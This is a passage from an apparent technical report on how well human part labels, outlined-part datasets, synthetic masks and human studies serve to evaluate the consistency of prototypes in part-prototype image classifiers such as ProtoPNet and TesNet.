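This evidence supports using the measuring box as a rough locator for ProtoPNet on cropped photographs. It doesn't show that the box is accurate enough to tell a throat from a breast, since the checks distinguish only bird from background. A direct test would compute the consistency score twice on the same trained networks and cropped photographs, first with the box on the activation peak and then with it on the pixels whose removal weakens the match most. If the two scores agreed, the choice of mapping would matter little for the published rankings.

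## How good a reference are human part labels?

CUB's part labels are a good reference for small parts, such as the eye, and a poorer one for large parts, such as the wing. We can't use them to test prototypes that follow a colour, a pattern or something in the background. A prototype can therefore fail the consistency test while following something a person would understand, or pass it without matching the bird at all.

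### Are the labels accurate?

People asked to click on a bird's wing choose slightly different points. In their benchmark for programs that predict part locations, Wah and colleagues account for this by dividing the distance between the predicted and labelled points by the standard deviation of the workers' clicks for that part. On this scale, an average worker is off by 1. They don't list the standard deviations in pixels, so the paper doesn't show how much more the clicks vary on a wing than on an eye. But readers could calculate this, because Wah and colleagues released several workers' clicks for each training photograph.

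Taking the median of the five clicks reduces random errors. If the clicks scatter independently in a bell curve around the same spot, the median's standard deviation is about 54% of a single click's. Clicks with a standard deviation of 10 pixels would then give labels with a standard deviation of about 5. That is small compared with the 36 pixels the measuring box allows in each direction, but more significant for purity, which allows only 16.

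The median can't correct an error that most workers share. If most of them mark the wing at the shoulder, the label will be near the shoulder no matter how many people click.

The flag that marks a part as visible can also be wrong. If workers mark a visible leg as hidden, the main text's version of the consistency score counts a miss for the leg in that photograph, while the supplement's version leaves the photograph out. In their benchmark, Wah and colleagues treat a visibility mistake as seriously as the worst possible location, giving a program an error of 5 standard deviations for either.

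Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, asked paid Mechanical Turk workers and bird enthusiasts to mark the position and visibility of 11 bird parts. The two groups did equally well. The averages in their chart range from 0.8 to 1.9 incorrect parts per photograph, depending on the group and on how many people's answers were combined. These results suggest that marking parts doesn't require much knowledge of birds and that small numbers of mistakes are normal, though the study didn't check CUB's own labels, which cover 15 parts.

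### Wrong species labels

Naming the species is much harder. When Van Horn and colleagues asked workers to choose among 37 kinds of bird, they got more than 30% wrong even when ten workers voted on each photograph. CUB relied on such workers to filter its photo search results. Its labels are better than this error rate suggests because most of the search results were already correct.

Experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology then checked all of CUB and found 494 photographs with the wrong species label. Of these, 252 show species that aren't in the dataset, and 242 belong to another of its 200 classes. Van Horn and colleagues give the error rate as about 4.4%, although 494 out of 11,788 is 4.2%.

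These errors affect the consistency score because the species label determines which photographs a prototype is tested on. If the errors are spread evenly, each species has about 1.2 of them among its 29 or so test photographs. Suppose a prototype keeps to its part in 85% of correctly labelled photographs, and the part is visible in 28 of the test photographs. As calculated earlier, the prototype has a 76% chance of passing. If one of those 28 photographs shows another species and the prototype misses the part in it, the chance falls to 62%.

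This is close to the worst case for one error, because a sparrow labelled as the wrong species still has a head, and a head prototype may well land on it. But the totals don't show whether some species have far more errors than others. Species that people often confuse could each have several mislabelled photographs.

The other two scores depend less on species labels. For stability, a wrong label only means that the test includes a bird the prototype wasn't trained to recognise. Purity is calculated without species labels, so they affect it only through training. That effect may be small. Van Horn and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the expert-approved photographs was about as accurate as one trained on the original set, though they didn't test prototypes.

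CUB also lacks many difficult photographs. Van Horn and colleagues had experts label the raw search results and found that CUB's workers had thrown out an average of 11.6% of the correct photographs of each species, and that these tended to be the hardest ones. A prototype that keeps to the head in CUB's clearer pictures may do worse when the bird is distant or half hidden, so the published scores are probably somewhat too high for every network.

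### Does one point represent a whole part?

An accurate point can still describe a part poorly. The following table assumes three parts of plausible size in a 224-pixel picture, each with its labelled point in the middle. It also assumes that a prototype always peaks on the part and is equally likely to peak anywhere on it.

| Part | Assumed size in pixels | Point inside the measuring box | Point inside the purity patch |
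| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye | 12 × 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Belly | 80 × 60 | 90% | 21% |
| Wing | 120 × 50 | 60% | 17% |

All three prototypes keep perfectly to their part. The eye prototype always passes the consistency test and the belly prototype usually does, but the wing prototype has only about a 1% chance of passing if the wing is visible in 28 photographs. Both the belly and the wing prototype score very low on purity.

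The scores are supposed to measure whether a prototype keeps to the same part, not how specific it is within that part. A user might reasonably prefer a prototype that stays on the wing bar to one that moves over the whole wing. But the eye prototype in the example also moves over its whole part, and because the eye is small, its scores don't drop.

Wah and colleagues' own benchmark partly avoids this problem, since its unit of error is larger for parts on which the workers' clicks vary more. A consistency score could also give each part its own tolerance, for example three times the spread of its clicks. This tolerance still wouldn't measure the part's size, because workers might agree closely on the centre of a large belly, which would then get a small tolerance. Outlines of the parts would solve the problem properly, but CUB outlines only the whole bird.

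### A prototype that responds to either wing

CUB also labels left and right parts separately, whereas training on mirrored photographs encourages a network to treat the two sides alike. Carmichael and colleagues merge the left and right labels for this reason, but Huang and colleagues keep them separate.

In the earlier example, where each photograph showed only one wing, leaving out hidden parts was enough for a prototype that always landed on the visible wing to pass. It isn't enough for species that people often photograph in flight or from behind. Suppose that both wings are visible in 12 of 29 photographs, and that the prototype chooses each of them half the time:

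| Visible in the photograph | Photographs | Lands on the left wing | Lands on the right wing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left wing only | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Right wing only | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Both wings | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The left wing is visible in 21 photographs and inside the box in 15 of them, a share of 0.71. The share for the right wing is 14 out of 20, or 0.70. The prototype fails, although it lands on a wing in every photograph. Merging the two wing labels raises its share to 1.00.

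Having separate left and right labels should be less of a problem for legs, because a perched bird's legs are close together and one box can often contain both labels. It should also be less of a problem for eyes, because most photographs show only one. Wing prototypes are therefore at a particular disadvantage, in addition to the one caused by the wing's size.

Separate labels for left and right parts can also lower the stability score. If noise moves a peak from the left wing to the right, the part vector changes and the photograph counts as a failure, though it would count as a success if the labels were merged. Neither paper scores the same networks both ways, so the size of the effect on the published results is unknown.

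### Should a good prototype match a named part at all?

Carmichael and colleagues list three requirements for a part-prototype network: its prototypes must correspond to object parts, each prototype must come from a real image patch, and a simple sum or tree must combine the matches. Huang and colleagues also hold that prototypes must correspond to object parts. On this view, an explanation misleads a reader who takes a prototype for a head detector when it isn't one.

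Nauta and colleagues make the same assumption but are less strict about exceptions. They suggest that a few of PIP-Net's low-purity prototypes may still mean something to a person, and give as examples prototypes for "anything bright blue", human skin and tree leaves.

A prototype that responds to blue is the best argument against relying on part labels alone. On a bird that is blue all over, it might land on the crown in one photograph, the wing in the next and the belly in a third. It would fail the consistency test because it wouldn't land on any one part in a large enough share of the photographs. Yet a person looking at the patches would easily see that they are all blue, perhaps more easily than they would see what the patches from a nape prototype have in common. A prototype for dark streaks could fail in the same way if the streaks run from the breast to the belly.

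CUB's 312 visual attributes could be used to test such prototypes, because they include the colours and patterns of particular parts, with fifteen choices for the belly's colour, for instance. For each photograph, one could find the parts inside the measuring box and check whether the workers had described any of them as blue. A prototype would pass as a colour prototype if nearly all its boxes contained a blue part, and if they did so more often than randomly placed boxes. On an entirely blue bird, almost any box would contain a blue part, so the test would have to include other species. The labels would also add some noise, since Wah and colleagues warn that attribute labels depend more on the worker's opinion than species labels do.

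A person can recognise leaves and human skin, so a prototype that always matches leaves has a clear meaning, but it describes the bird's surroundings. If a network recognises a species partly by leaves, it may fail when the same bird sits on a fence. A user who knew about this prototype would be right to trust the network less. A low part score is appropriate here, though a user can't tell the reason from the score alone.

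A prototype that matches the background can also pass under these labels. If a prototype always matched the branch under a perched bird, 25 pixels below the labelled point of a leg, the leg would be inside the measuring box every time. The prototype would count as perfectly consistent, and anyone who looked up its most common part would call it a leg prototype. Carmichael and colleagues describe this risk in general terms and attribute it to both the size of the box and CUB labelling only birds. This prototype would fail on purity, which uses a smaller patch, but one that matched the branch 10 pixels below the leg would still pass.

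CUB's bird outlines provide a simple check. If a prototype's peak lies outside the outline in most photographs, the prototype probably isn't matching a part of the bird, whatever its box contains. The check is imprecise on a 7 by 7 grid and would work better for networks with finer grids.

Which view is right depends on what users are supposed to learn from an explanation. ProtoPNet's basic claim is that one image patch looks like another, and a prototype that matches the colour blue can satisfy it. The stronger claim is that each prototype stands for one part of the bird, and part labels are a suitable way to test that. The designers of these networks usually make the stronger claim, so they can't object to the test. But a failed test shows only that a prototype doesn't keep to a labelled part. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the failing prototypes follow a colour or pattern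 that people would recognise, so their results can't show what share of all prototypes are meaningless.

### Outlined parts in photographs

PartImageNet avoids some of CUB's limitations by outlining parts, whereas CUB marks even a large part with a single point. It covers 41 kinds of part in 24,095 photographs. Huang and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, TesNet and their own network on it.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet's consistency | TesNet's consistency | TesNet's lead | TesNet's lead on CUB |
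| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet34 | 15.6 | 42.8 | 27.2 | 38.2 |
| ResNet152 | 27.3 | 36.7 | 9.4 | 20.3 |
| VGG19 | 15.7 | 23.9 | 8.2 | 15.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 11.6 | 47.3 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 10.6 | 48.1 | 37.5 | 41.0 |

ProtoPNet's consistency is between 10.6 and 27.3, so most of its prototypes fail here as well. As on CUB, Huang and colleagues' network is first on all five backbones, TesNet second and ProtoPNet third. On both datasets, TesNet's lead over ProtoPNet is smallest with VGG19, next smallest with ResNet152 and largest with DenseNet161. This is good evidence that the large differences between these three networks don't come from a peculiarity of CUB's labelled points.

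ProtoTree, ProtoPool and Deformable ProtoPNet weren't included, so we can't settle the closer comparisons, such as whether ProtoPool would still rank above ProtoPNet and ProtoTree below it.

The lower scores also don't prove that prototypes are less consistent than they appear on CUB, because PartImageNet has different photographs as well as different labels, and includes many kinds of object besides birds. Huang and colleagues don't explain in their supplement when an outlined part counts as being inside the measuring box. Requiring the whole outline to fit would make the test very hard for large parts, whereas accepting any overlap would make it easy. Outlining the parts in a sample of CUB photographs and scoring the same networks against both kinds of label would show how much the scores depend on marking parts with points instead of outlines.

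ProtoPNet's stability, by contrast, is higher on PartImageNet (69.1 to 72.7) than on CUB (53.8 to 60.4). This could be because PartImageNet has fewer labelled parts per object, so a box that moves slightly is less likely to gain or lose one. It could also be because more boxes contain no labelled part.

### Exact masks in artificial pictures

The part labels in FunnyBirds, the computer-generated dataset, contain no human error because the software that draws each bird also determines which pixels belong to each part. Michalski and colleagues used the dataset's 50 classes, built from 26 part designs with different colours and shapes, to develop their method of splitting mixed prototypes. They chose it because its concepts have exact definitions, which let them check a split automatically before involving users.

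Even exact masks don't settle what should count as one concept. In one of Michalski and colleagues' examples, some of a prototype's patches show a red wing together with a leg, and others show only a leg. They treat the prototype as a mixture of two concepts and split it. But a person might reasonably say that it was a leg prototype all along and that the wing just happened to be in some of the patches. Someone has to choose a rule for patches that touch two parts, just as Huang and colleagues had to choose a box size.

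Artificial birds are also easier to divide into parts than real ones. Michalski and colleagues note that the features in FunnyBirds don't overlap, while a real bird's throat merges into its breast without a visible border. A network that does well on FunnyBirds can separate distinct parts but might still confuse a sparrow's throat with its breast.

### Asking people directly

If prototypes are meant to be understood, the most direct test is to show them to people. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) did this with Mechanical Turk workers in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*. They trained six part-prototype networks, all with a ResNet-18 backbone, on CUB, on photographs of cars, and on a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives. They outlined the area where a prototype's activation was above 70% instead of drawing a rectangle, which could mislead.

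In one experiment, workers saw two prototypes from different networks, each as a single picture with the area marked, and could choose one, both or neither. The instructions described a good patch as one that contains only relevant and identifying parts of the subject. In another experiment, workers saw each prototype next to the region it matched in a new photograph and judged whether the two regions were conceptually close. Matches such as a face with a paw were not supposed to count.

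| Network | Prototype accepted on its own | Prototype and match accepted as similar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |

Workers accepted 89.56% of ProtoTree's prototypes, although ProtoTree ranks last when part labels are the reference. These results are compatible because a worker who sees one picture can't tell whether the prototype keeps to the same part in others.

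The similarity experiment is closer to what the consistency score measures, and ProtoTree's acceptance falls to 34.97% in it. TesNet ranks first among the five networks, as it does when consistency is scored with CUB's part labels, but the rest of the order differs. ProtoPNet is second here and next to last on consistency. If each network appeared equally often, each percentage comes from about 570 judgements and has a standard error of about 2 points. ProtoPNet's 5-point lead over ProtoTree could then be chance, but its lead of nearly 9 points over ProtoPool is unlikely to be. Purity also puts ProtoPNet above ProtoPool, so two of the three references rank this pair in the opposite order from the consistency score.

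People rejected more than half of the matches even for TesNet. One reason may be that looking similar is a stricter requirement than being the same part. A brown head and a yellow head have the same part labels, but a worker may not find them alike. Davoodi and colleagues suggest that Deformable ProtoPNet did poorly partly because its marked areas are small, which leaves less surrounding area that could look similar by chance. Human judgement therefore depends on the size of the marked area, much as the consistency score depends on the size of the box.

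These percentages combine results for birds, cars, and cats and dogs, so they can't be compared directly with scores from CUB. Davoodi and colleagues have released the workers' answers, so someone could separate out those for birds and compare them with the part labels for the same prototypes. This would test the labels much better than comparing the rankings of whole networks.

Results depend on what people are asked as well as on who is asked. In a third experiment, Davoodi and colleagues showed workers the ten strongest matches for a photograph and asked which class the network had predicted. For ProtoPNet they guessed correctly 96.0% of the time, even though workers had found only 40.4% of its matches similar. Each match came with a class number and a confidence value, so a worker could answer by picking the class number that appeared most often near the top. People can therefore work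 out a network's prediction without seeing a resemblance between its prototypes and the photograph. Pach and colleagues' test is harder to solve in this way because it left out the numerical scores.

People also don't always agree with one another. In Michalski and colleagues' study, participants sorted the patches of mixed prototypes into two concepts. They agreed on 89% of the choices for birds and 87% for cars, but only 50% for cats and dogs, perhaps because some of those prototypes mixed more than two concepts. Human judgments can't be used to separate good prototypes from slightly worse ones when people agree only half the time.

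Human judgement is also slow. The participants needed about six minutes for ten bird prototypes, including the sorting. At that pace, one person would need about 20 hours to judge ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes, and a designer comparing several networks would need many such people. With part labels, a computer can score all the prototypes each time the network changes, with no further human work. A practical compromise would be to score every prototype with the labels and show people a random sample of those that pass and those that fail. The sample would reveal how often a failing prototype follows a recognisable colour or pattern, and how often a passing one matches a branch.
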